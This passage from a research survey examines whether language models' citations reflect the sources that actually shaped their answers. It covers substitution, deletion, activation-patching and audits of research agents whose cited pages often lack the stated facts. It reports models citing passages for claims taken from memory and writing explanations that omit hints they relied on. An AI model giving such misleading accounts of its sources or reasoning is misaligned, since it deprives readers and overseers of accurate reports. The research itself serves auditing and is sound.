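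3. They replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
4. The model answers again. If it gives the false number, the researchers attribute the claim to the passages. If it repeats the original number, they attribute the claim to memory.

They usually set a case aside when the answer contains neither number, or both.

One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The altered passages dated the film to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still dated it to 1977, named Jerry Reed as the actor and cited three passages. The prompt no longer contained 1977, so in that run the year must have come from the model's weights. The actor's name, which is what the user wanted to know, may still have come from the passages, so the test identifies only the origin of the year.

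In another case, the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967. The same model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The year is wrong, but it clearly came from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 800 factual questions each.

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
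| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The rate tended to rise with size in the Qwen family, although the middle three models differed only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four largest models also cited passages for 93% to 98% of the claims that came from the passages, so a reader could tell almost nothing about which kind of claim it was from whether it had a citation.

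When a model makes a claim from memory and cites an altered passage for it, the citation is wrong as well as unfaithful, because the passage contains a different number or none. With the original passages, the same sentence and citation would usually look flawless.

### How the edit affects the rate

The rates depend heavily on how false the new number is. Abbas and colleagues varied the distance for two models.

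| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to accept a film date that is off by three years than one that is off by 150. The test therefore partly measures how implausible the edit was, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the result is better described as resistance to contradicting evidence than as provenance. Small changes come closest to measuring provenance, and they give the lowest rates of resistance.

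The problem appears in one of their own examples, where Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, although the altered passages gave 1866. The software treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and scaled all others, so it moved this medieval date by more than eight centuries. Rejecting such a date is good judgement. The software rarely mishandled numbers this way, and excluding those cases lowered the model's rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

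The rate also depended on the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

People checking the automatic labels found a more serious flaw in an early version of the experiment. The software had changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage could be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title, but the software attributed the answer to memory. In 31% to 95% of the answers attributed to memory, depending on the condition, the original number was still visible in a title or the question. After the correction, the rate of answers attributed to memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating the test requires searching the entire prompt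 for remaining copies of the fact, including in metadata and captions.

### Answers that object to the edited source

Some answers fit neither outcome. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered year, 2029, and cited two passages. Its output then included a comment that the dates looked unusually high and that the source might contain an error. Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as an objection if it gave the altered number, stated the original one and questioned the source.

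Qwen2.5-14B did this in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. Llama-3.1-8B did it in five, Qwen2.5-7B in one, and the smaller models never did. Qwen2.5-14B still objected in 43 cases when the year had moved by just two to five years, so the behaviour isn't only a response to impossible dates.

The result depends heavily on how researchers classify answers that follow the passage while objecting to it. Abbas and colleagues attributed them to the passages because they state the altered number. Excluding them would have raised the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 13.3% to 20.0%, and counting all 140 as claims from memory would have raised it to 47%. Three graduate students who labelled 120 of the model's answers often attributed such answers to memory. The majority disagreed with the automatic label on 20 answers, 15 of which were of this kind.

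An objection is more useful to an auditor than either label because it shows what the source contains and that the model has conflicting information, so the auditor knows to check. A citation attached to 1977 or 2029 without comment would not reveal the conflict.

### Why entailment checks missed the difference

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment check could tell if a claim came from a model's memory or from the passages. They measured how often the check would rate a randomly chosen memory claim as less supported than a randomly chosen passage claim. Guessing would score 0.5. Their main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models. Three other checkers did little better, and the average over all 24 combinations of checker and model was 0.53.

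They explain the result by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This fits ordinary use but not their experiment, where the passages no longer agreed with the model's answers from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages cited for memory claims contained the number in the claim, while 96.5% of those cited for other claims did. A simple text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Yet the entailment checker gave the memory claims a higher average score, 0.33 compared with 0.21 for the other claims.

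The experiment therefore shows that these checkers overlook wrong numbers, which a better checker could catch. But even a better checker could not tell whether the model took a correct year from the passage or from memory. Abbas and colleagues also compared ten automatic methods for detecting claims made from memory, and none was accurate enough to flag individual claims reliably.

Entailment is an imperfect test of support too. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, point out that such checks usually consider only the cited passages, so they can't detect that a more credible one was available. In one of their examples, the answer takes the concept of inertia from a science-fiction film script. The researchers had people rate the citations in 1,200 answers. On 1,000 of these, a widely used entailment score correlated at 0.41 with the ratings of individual statements. The researchers'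 own method, which also considers the question, the rest of the answer and the uncited passages, correlated at 0.73.

### What resistance to a false edit shows

A model that keeps the original number after the passage is altered can produce that number without reading it in the prompt. The true passage may still have contributed to the first answer. In the first run, the passage agreed with the weights, and the model could have read the number from the passage. In the second, the passage contradicted the weights, and the model may have noticed the conflict and fallen back on memory. Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation allow a model to respond to altered evidence in this way.

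Other experiments make such a switch plausible. *ClashEval* (2024) tested models on questions where only the model's own answer or only the passage was right. When the passage was wrong, Claude Opus kept its own answer in 58.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 32.7%. When the passage was right, both models followed it in about 90% of cases. A model can therefore reject many false passages and still depend on true ones.

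A model can also follow an altered passage even when it can produce the original number without one. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages, and it produced the original number for 220 claims. In the main experiment, it followed the altered passage for 191 of those claims and repeated the original number for the other 29 (13.2%). It repeated the original number for 2.9% of the claims where it couldn't produce that number unaided.

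Inventing more of the document can reduce the conflict. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles with fictitious ones, kept the sentences and their logic intact, and changed the questions to match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real documents and 92.3% with the fictitious ones. Across the nine models tested, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about the fictitious documents were the real-world answer.

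Models were less accurate when about half of the names and numbers were fictitious than when all of them were, which suggests that mixing familiar and false details causes some of the errors. The substitution test creates such a mixture by changing one number in an otherwise familiar text. But Tighidet and colleagues did not test citations, and their result shows only that models can work from a document when they can't rely much on memory. It doesn't show how much models rely on the document when the subject is familiar.

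Whether resistance is a fault depends on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a passage that names David Nutter as the director of a film that the model associates with Gus Trikonis. The model should answer "Nutter" if the user asks for an answer based on the document, and "Trikonis" if the user asks for the model's own knowledge. A hospital that uses software to summarize a patient's record wants the summary to give the record's date even if the date looks odd, ideally with an objection like the one about *Jersey Shore*.

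A claim that follows the edit is easier to interpret. The model could hardly have dated the iPhone to 1967 without the passages, so they determined the year in that run. They probably mattered in the first run too, although the model might have recalled the year from memory, since the original passages agreed with it. The result doesn't confirm which passage the model used, because the researchers changed the year in all of them. If three of five passages contain the year, the model may have read it in one and cited another. Changing only the cited passage would test the citation itself, but the passages would contradict each other and the model would have to choose between them.

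### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The studies report percentages that look alike but measure different things.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | The citation moves to a document with planted words | Answers that repeat the original statement | 12% to 57% |
| Khan and Bhuyan | The citation moves to a relevant passage because of planted words | All sentences with one citation, in answers that kept to the format | 2.9% to 14.8% |
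| Abbas and colleagues | The answer keeps a number that is no longer in the passages | Claims with a replaceable number and a clear outcome | 1.2% to 15.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Readers can't trace the statement to the passages, the question or the rest of the answer | All statements | 3.1% |

The same claim can fail one test and pass another. If researchers replaced Heath Ledger's name with another actor's in every passage, Qwen2.5-7B might well give the new name, so the claim would count as based on the passages even though its citation moved in the planting test. If a model answered "Berlin" from memory and cited the right document, the answer would probably pass the planting test and fail the substitution test. Readers in the study by Xu and colleagues would have attributed that answer to the retrieved passages, since they looked for the content of each statement and couldn't tell where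 the model had got it. The similar upper figures in the two 2026 experiments are therefore a coincidence and don't confirm each other.

Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. The tests detect different failures, the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, and their own uncorrected results were also higher because of the passage titles. The titles explain the difference between their corrected and uncorrected results, but can't explain the rates for Command R+, because a planting test doesn't depend on removing a fact from the prompt.

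Even the two planting studies got different results on questions from the same source. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the rate on Natural Questions was 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model Khan and Bhuyan tested. They also used a prompt that required one citation per sentence, a fixed span of four words and a score that covered every claim. Counting every claim explains only part of the gap, because the 57% for Command R+ would still be nearly 40% of all cases if about two-thirds of its new answers repeated the original statement. No experiment has varied the other factors one at a time.

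The choice of documents can matter as much as the choice of model. With the same model, prompt and scoring, Khan and Bhuyan measured rates of 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. A hospital that wants the rate for its own software would have to run the test on its own records.

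## Measurements of influence by deleting text and by inspecting the network

Deletion removes a passage from the prompt altogether, whereas planting and substitution change the passage's content. After deleting a passage, the researcher calculates how probable the model's original answer is without it. This gives each passage its own score, so an auditor can rank the passages behind a single answer. But the calculation needs the probability of each token, and Abbas and colleagues point out that the strongest commercial models don't expose the probabilities they needed. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models.

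### Deleting one passage

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage *s* as

log *p*(answer | question, all passages) − log *p*(answer | question, all passages except *s*).

Suppose a hospital's software answers a question about a patient's daily warfarin dose with "7 mg". With the whole record in the prompt, that answer has a probability of 0.90. Deleting the admission note, which contains the dose, lowers the probability to 0.02, so the note scores ln(0.90 / 0.02) = 3.8. Deleting a note about the patient's diet leaves the probability at 0.90, so that note scores zero. A negative score would mean a passage made the answer less likely.

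A researcher without access to probabilities can have the model write a new answer after each deletion and compare the wording, but this is a much rougher measure. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter model on the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents out of ten. By this measure, one of the cited documents had only weak influence, while seven of the eight uncited ones had strong influence.

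The scores don't support such a sharp contrast. They averaged 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the "weak" document must have scored at least 0.65. Deleting almost any document changed nearly all the wording, so the scores reflect how unstable the model's text was more than which documents it relied on. Scoring a fixed answer avoids this problem.

### ContextCite

Leave-one-out scores need a separate calculation for each passage, and they never show what happens when two passages are missing at once. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many sentences at a time:

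1. The system splits the source text into sentences and deletes each one with a probability of one half. It repeats this to get, for example, 32 different versions of the prompt.
2. For each version, it calculates the probability *p* of the original answer and converts it to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit.
3. It fits the formula log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't.
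4. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of sentence *i*.

The fit penalizes large weights, which sets most weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also means that fewer versions are needed, and 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In one example, Llama-3-70B stated that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The text about the album's release had the highest score, 7.96, followed by the text listing the bands he had worked with, at 5.17.

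Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. First, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. Second, they made new random deletions, summed the scores of the remaining sentences each time, and checked whether these sums ranked the deletions in the same order as the answer's actual probabilities. They ran both tests on two small models and three datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each dataset. With 32 versions of the prompt, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, text similarity and two methods that read signals from inside the network.

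Both tests define importance by the effect of deletion, so they show that the scores predict what deletion will do, but not that the answer came from the high-scoring sentences. A third experiment comes closer to an independent check because the researchers knew the cause in advance. They hid instructions in the source text that changed the model's response, and ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score in more than 95% of cases.

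Deleting text can also mislead an auditor. If a text reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. Another problem arises when one statement in an answer follows from another. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", and only the birth year is in the source. When ContextCite scores the second statement, it keeps the first in place, so the model can still calculate the age after the source sentence is deleted, and the age may appear to have no source.

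### Two copies of one fact

Deletion is least reliable when the source text contains the same information twice, as when a patient's warfarin dose is in both the admission note and the pharmacy list.

| Left in the prompt | Probability of "7 mg" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Admission note only | 0.89 | 2.09 |
| Pharmacy list only | 0.89 | 2.09 |
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.89 |

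Deleting either document alone gives a leave-one-out score of ln(0.90 / 0.89) = 0.01. An auditor would conclude that neither had any influence, although the answer depends entirely on the two of them.

ContextCite does better here because about a quarter of its random versions lack both documents. If all four combinations are equally common and the fit has no penalty, each document gets a weight of 3.04, the difference between the average log-odds with and without it. But the fitted formula adds up separate effects, so it can't represent that either document is enough. It predicts a probability of 0.65 when one document is missing, while the true figure is 0.89.

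With five copies, ContextCite can fail too. Each random deletion has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five, so a run of 32 deletions has a 36% chance of never removing all five at once. All five copies then score close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest keeping some deletions out of the fit and checking whether the formula predicts their effects.

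Tests of deletion methods may understate how poorly these methods handle repeated facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure for building attribution benchmarks that masks each part of a page in turn and discards questions with ambiguous results. The procedure kept 68% of the 115 questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% of the 30 whose fact was repeated. Benchmarks built this way underrepresent the cases that deletion handles worst.

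The model's memory of a fact acts like another copy of it, which deleting text from the prompt cannot remove. Trinh and colleagues tried to separate what a model knows from what it reads by rescaling leave-one-out scores. They set negative scores to zero, divide each score by the total, and attribute the answer to a passage if its share is at least 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of passages. In the warfarin example, each document would have a share of about one half, so the method would correctly identify both. However, at least one passage must reach 1/*k* whenever any score is positive. If the model knows an answer by heart and deleting a passage lowers the answer's probability even slightly, the method will still attribute the answer to at least one passage.

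### Making deletion cheaper

Scoring every sentence of a long document by leave-one-out can take far more computation than generating the answer. AttriBoT reduces this computation with several shortcuts. It reuses calculations for the part of the prompt before the deleted sentence, which made the process about 1.6 times as fast in practice. It can also delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the influential paragraphs. Finally, it can use a small model from the same family to score the large model's answer.

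Liu and colleagues found that sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and that scores from a 1-billion-parameter model still correlated at 0.88. Together, the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times as fast as it was without them, and about 30 times as fast as generating the answer. At that speed, an organization could score every answer.

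The shortcuts approximate leave-one-out scores, so they have the same redundancy problem. Using a small model may add another error, because a large model can contain facts that a small one doesn't. For those facts, the small model will depend more on the passage than the large one did.

### Rewarding citations for their influence

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used deletion to improve the citations that a model writes. For each statement, the model proposes up to ten citations, each of which is a set of sentences *E* from the prompt. The reward adds the drop in the statement's log-probability when *E* is missing to the change when only *E* remains. These are close relatives of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The terms for the full text cancel, which leaves

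reward = log *p*(statement | only *E*) − log *p*(statement | everything except *E*).

In the warfarin example, citing both documents earns a reward of ln(0.90 / 0.02) = 3.8. Citing one earns zero because the other still supports the answer, and citing the diet note earns −3.8. The reward therefore works well when two documents support the same answer, as long as one of the proposed citations includes both. It is less useful when the model already knows the fact, because every citation then earns about zero.

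Chuang and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite sentences and tested it on five sets of questions about long texts. Its citation F1, which combines how fully the citations support the statements with how relevant they are, averaged 73.8. Choosing the proposed citation with the highest reward raised the score to 77.5. Training the model to prefer such citations raised it to 77.9 without deleting any text when answering, and doing both raised it to 79.1.

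The training needed a correction for length. Citations with high rewards tended to be slightly longer, and without the correction the model learned to cite more text instead of better text. Its F1 on one dataset fell from 64.1 before training to 60.5.

A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the cited text supported each statement. The improvement therefore shows that selecting citations for influence also improves support. The evaluation didn't measure influence, so it can't establish whether the trained model's citations identify the text that influenced it.

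The study suggests that support and influence often coincide when a model works from a long document. Chuang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 256 deletions per answer and used the sentences it ranked most influential as citations. These citations scored 68.9 for support, compared with 65.6 for citations that GPT-4o wrote on request.

### Steering an explanation towards influential words

*Faithfulness Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) used measurements of influence to help generate free-text explanations. It adapted the hint test used on reasoning traces, but had the model explain its choice after answering. The test used 1,000 changed answers to multiple-choice questions for each type of hint.

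Their method doesn't delete anything. It traces the answer back through the layers of the network and gives each token *i* of the question a relevance score *R*ᵢ between 0 and 1. While the model writes its explanation, the method adds to the attention that three of its layers pay to those tokens, meaning the weight each token has in the calculation:

new attention to token *i* = old attention + α*R*ᵢ.

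The constant α sets the strength. If α is too high, the text becomes repetitive, so the researchers used the highest value that kept it readable.

The table shows the percentage of explanations that a language model judged to rely on the hint, before and after the intervention. The general prompt asked only for the reasons behind the choice. The direct prompt also asked the model to specify any hint from outside the question.

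| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B, general prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, direct prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained without authorization | 8.6 → 15.9 | 48.3 → 62.3 | 14.1 → 29.6 |
| Answer in markup around the question | 3.0 → 10.0 | 7.2 → 13.4 | 11.6 → 22.3 |
| Someone's opinion, such as a professor's | 36.1 → 47.7 | 59.4 → 65.6 | 66.3 → 69.1 |
| Answer in a piece of grading code | 2.8 → 10.7 | 24.5 → 25.8 | 14.4 → 17.3 |

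The intervention raised every figure, but with the general prompt, most of Llama's explanations still left out the hint. For three of the four hints, asking Llama directly helped more than the intervention did. An auditor can ask directly without access to the network, although this was much less effective on Qwen. When Alon and colleagues adjusted α separately for each answer, which took about seven attempts per explanation, the Llama figures for the general prompt rose further, to between 15.2% and 62.3%.

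The test checks for only one cause, a hint that the researchers planted. An explanation that mentions the hint can still be wrong about everything else, and the study doesn't measure that. An auditor with access to the network might do better to look at the relevance scores, which already point to particular words in the question.

### Whether influence reveals origin

An auditor might use influence scores to tell whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods on claims that their substitution test had already assigned to one source or the other. The scores below, averaged over six models, give the chance that a method ranks a random memory claim as more likely to come from memory than a random passage claim. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

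| What the method measures | Number of methods | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed number when all passages are removed | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same change over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating particular passages | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim, or which answer has the larger likelihood margin | 2 | 0.51 and 0.46 |

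Measuring at the disputed number helps because a sentence has about a dozen tokens and only one of them contains the fact in question. But the researchers already knew which number was disputed. When they instead applied the best method to every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B and used the most suspicious one, the method's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random deletions per claim. ContextCite scored 0.507, no better than guessing, and simple leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. They argue that deletion measures how much a passage adds to a claim's probability, and that redundancy can keep this amount low regardless of where the claim came from.

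Signals measured only while the passages were in the prompt carried almost no information about origin. These signals were the probability of the disputed number and how evenly the model spread its predictions at that point. On five of the six models, they scored between 0.46 and 0.58, and the margin of error always included 0.5, the score expected by chance. The sixth model had only six memory claims. If a model already gives a high probability to 1977 as a film's release year, a passage with that date changes little. If the probability starts low, the same passage can raise it to the same level, so the model's predictions when it writes "1977" look the same in both cases.

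This is a problem for any monitor that tracks a model's output probabilities as it writes. The researchers did not test methods that read the network's internal states, which might retain more information. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing those states with and without the source text reveals a signal that the output doesn't contain. The signal shows whether the model was trained on the material, but the paper says it doesn't certify which source a particular answer used.

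### Knowing a fact and using it

The best methods in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues have the same limitation. They remove all the passages and look at what the model still predicts, which measures whether the fact is stored in the model. This often matches whether the model used its memory, because it can't answer from memory if the fact isn't stored. The two can differ when the fact is stored and also appears in a passage, as in the Berlin example.

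The researchers' method scored 0.78 on all the claims from Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.81 on claims whose number the model could not produce without the passages, but that figure depends on just six memory claims. It scored only 0.65 on claims whose number the model could produce without any passages. These included most of the memory claims, and they are where an auditor most needs the method.

Even 0.79 may overstate how well these methods work in ordinary use. A model is less likely to repeat the substitution test's false number when it can produce the true one without the source text. A method that detects this ability will therefore partly match the test's labels, even if it can't detect whether the model used the text.

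### When a warning is worth giving

An organization could still use an imperfect detector to flag claims that probably came from memory. Abbas and colleagues worked out when this pays. Let *c* be the cost of missing a memory claim, with the cost of a false flag set at 1. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. Each flag then brings an average gain of

precision × *c* − (1 − precision) = precision × (1 + *c*) − 1,

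which is positive only if

precision > 1 / (1 + *c*).

If both errors are equally bad, flagging does more good than harm only when more than half of the flags are right. The detector's precision peaked at 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B, so 100 flags would catch 45 memory claims and cast doubt on 55 sound citations. This peak was due more to the high share of memory claims in the model's answers than to better detection.

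The conclusion changes if a missed claim counts more than a false flag. A false flag only makes a reader check a good citation, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, while a missed claim leaves the reader with a false account of where the information came from. If a miss counts three times as much, flagging helps if precision is above 0.25, and the same 100 flags bring a gain of 45 × 3 − 55 = 80. With this weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by between zero and 7% for the other five models.

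The detector matters less when misses do enough harm. About one in five of the Qwen2.5-14B claims in this analysis came from memory, so flagging every claim would have a precision of 0.2 and would break even at *c* = 4. Above that ratio, a general warning on every citation would be better than no warning, which for high-stakes work may mean telling readers to check everything.

### Patching activations to find what triggers a citation

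Measurements at the output can't show what inside the network determines whether it cites a source. Van Dort and Heuss, in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produce a citation marker. They ran the model twice on each question, first with a relevant document and then with an unrelated sentence of the same form. In one example, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

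As a network processes text, it calculates a set of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into the other and leaves everything else alone. If the copy makes the model cite where it otherwise wouldn't, the copied activations help to cause citing. To measure this, the researchers compared the model's score for an opening bracket, which begins a citation, with its score for a full stop. They expressed the effect as

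(patched run − unrelated run) / (relevant run − unrelated run).

Suppose the bracket leads by 3 points in the run with the relevant document and trails by 3 in the other. If a patch eliminates the deficit in the second run, the effect is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the 6-point difference between the runs.

Patching suggested that the citation depends heavily on matching names. An early layer builds up information at the word "Uganda" in the document, and the network passes it on to the same word in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, yet replacing the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. These activations apparently record whether the name has already appeared in the document.

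Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the decision. Disrupting one could remove more than 60% of the effect, while restoring one usually recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must hold at once before the model cites.

Multiplying the output of these components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, and multiplying it by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. These results are good evidence that the components help control citing.

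The same components had much less effect on 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, where the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some failures were only errors of format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using a marker, but the mechanism accounts for only a small part of citing on these questions. The main experiments used one small model, short facts and single-sentence documents, and the patching covered only questions with the same sentence structure.

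### Whether citing runs parallel to answering

Van Dort and Heuss go further and conclude that the citation can come from a separate process that runs in parallel with answering. If so, a citation would not directly show where the answer came from. Their main evidence is that the activations at the answer itself, the word "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on citing. They had expected strong effects there if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

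But the evidence doesn't establish that answering and citing are separate processes. The paper also reports a cluster of effects at the answer's final tokens and describes a correct answer token as necessary for a citation, which suggests the two may be connected. On the harder questions, strengthening the citation components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. This suggests that those components play some part in answering, although a change in format could also have made more answers match the expected text.

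Another difficulty is that a model could pick the relevant document in each pair just by matching names, because that document contains both the name from the question and the answer, while the other contains neither. A document with the name but not the answer, such as "Uganda exports coffee", would test for this. A model that only matches names should cite it, while a model that cites the source of its answer should not.

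Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't check whether these overlap with the ones that produce the citation. There is good evidence that name matching triggers citations in this one model, but parallel processing remains a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could find and block the path that carries "Kampala" from the document to the answer. If the model still cited the document while answering from memory, its citation would not depend on having used the source.

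## Audits of citations in deployed search and research systems

Testing whether a cited page supports an answer is easier than testing whether the page influenced it, because researchers need only the answer and the page. They have therefore measured support on a large scale in commercial products.

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The testers gave each tool excerpts from news articles that a Google search could find within its first three results, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer, and some invented links. A year later, most links worked, but many of the linked pages didn't contain the facts they were cited for.

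### Working links and missing facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web, read pages and write a report with links. They drew 130 queries from two public benchmarks. Software split each report into sentences, paired every sentence with its links and fetched the pages. Each pair then went through three checks:

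1. The link returns a readable page.
2. The page is about the same topic as the sentence.
3. The page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

A language model made the second and third judgments. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed each check.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
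| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
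| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

The 11 commercial models scored between 39% and 77% on facts, although at least 94% of their links worked. A reader who opens a link will therefore usually find a page on the right subject, and may take that as confirmation without checking that the page contains the fact.

Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. But these comparisons may rest on few reports. The share of queries that yielded a report with citations is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, which fits 30 queries per model but not 130. The three open models produced such a report for only 17% to 40% of queries, so their scores are especially uncertain.

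### What the judge counted as a failure

The judge gave a pair zero on facts if the page contradicted the sentence or didn't contain the facts, or if the judge was uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, but the other 52.3% of its statements weren't necessarily false, or even contradicted by the pages. Counting a missing fact as a failure is reasonable, because a reader who looks for it won't find it. Counting uncertainty as a failure is harder to justify, since the judge may have been unsure only because a table loaded badly. Onweller and colleagues don't give separate figures for the three outcomes, so readers can't recalculate the scores under a different rule. They adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

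The way the software paired sentences with links may also have lowered the scores. The software applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so if a model wrote a sentence of its own followed by one from a source, both had to match the source. When a sentence had two links, the judge compared it with each page separately, so a sentence that took one figure from each page could fail both comparisons. These rules also affect comparisons between models, because some models link every sentence and others link once per paragraph.

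### More searching, fewer supported facts

For two models, Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) an agent could make. The table shows the percentage of pairs that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
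| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The scores fell by 62 and 22 percentage points. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, because an agent that has to combine more pages is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one.

Both models' scores fell, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is less certain. An agent limited to two calls can cite only a few pages, and the paper doesn't state how many citations each score is based on. GPT-5.4's 78.6%, for example, could come from 11 supported citations out of 14. Agents that search more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The result doesn't show that the reports became less true, because a fact missing from the cited page may be on another page the agent read.

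### A scale on which a contradicted citation passes

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection called CiteTrace. In March and April 2026, they asked ten models with built-in web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine to bicycles. The responses contained 1.27 million citations, and the researchers could retrieve the cited pages for 63% of them. After removing fragments such as bare code, they had 761,495 pairs of a cited passage and a page. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored each pair.

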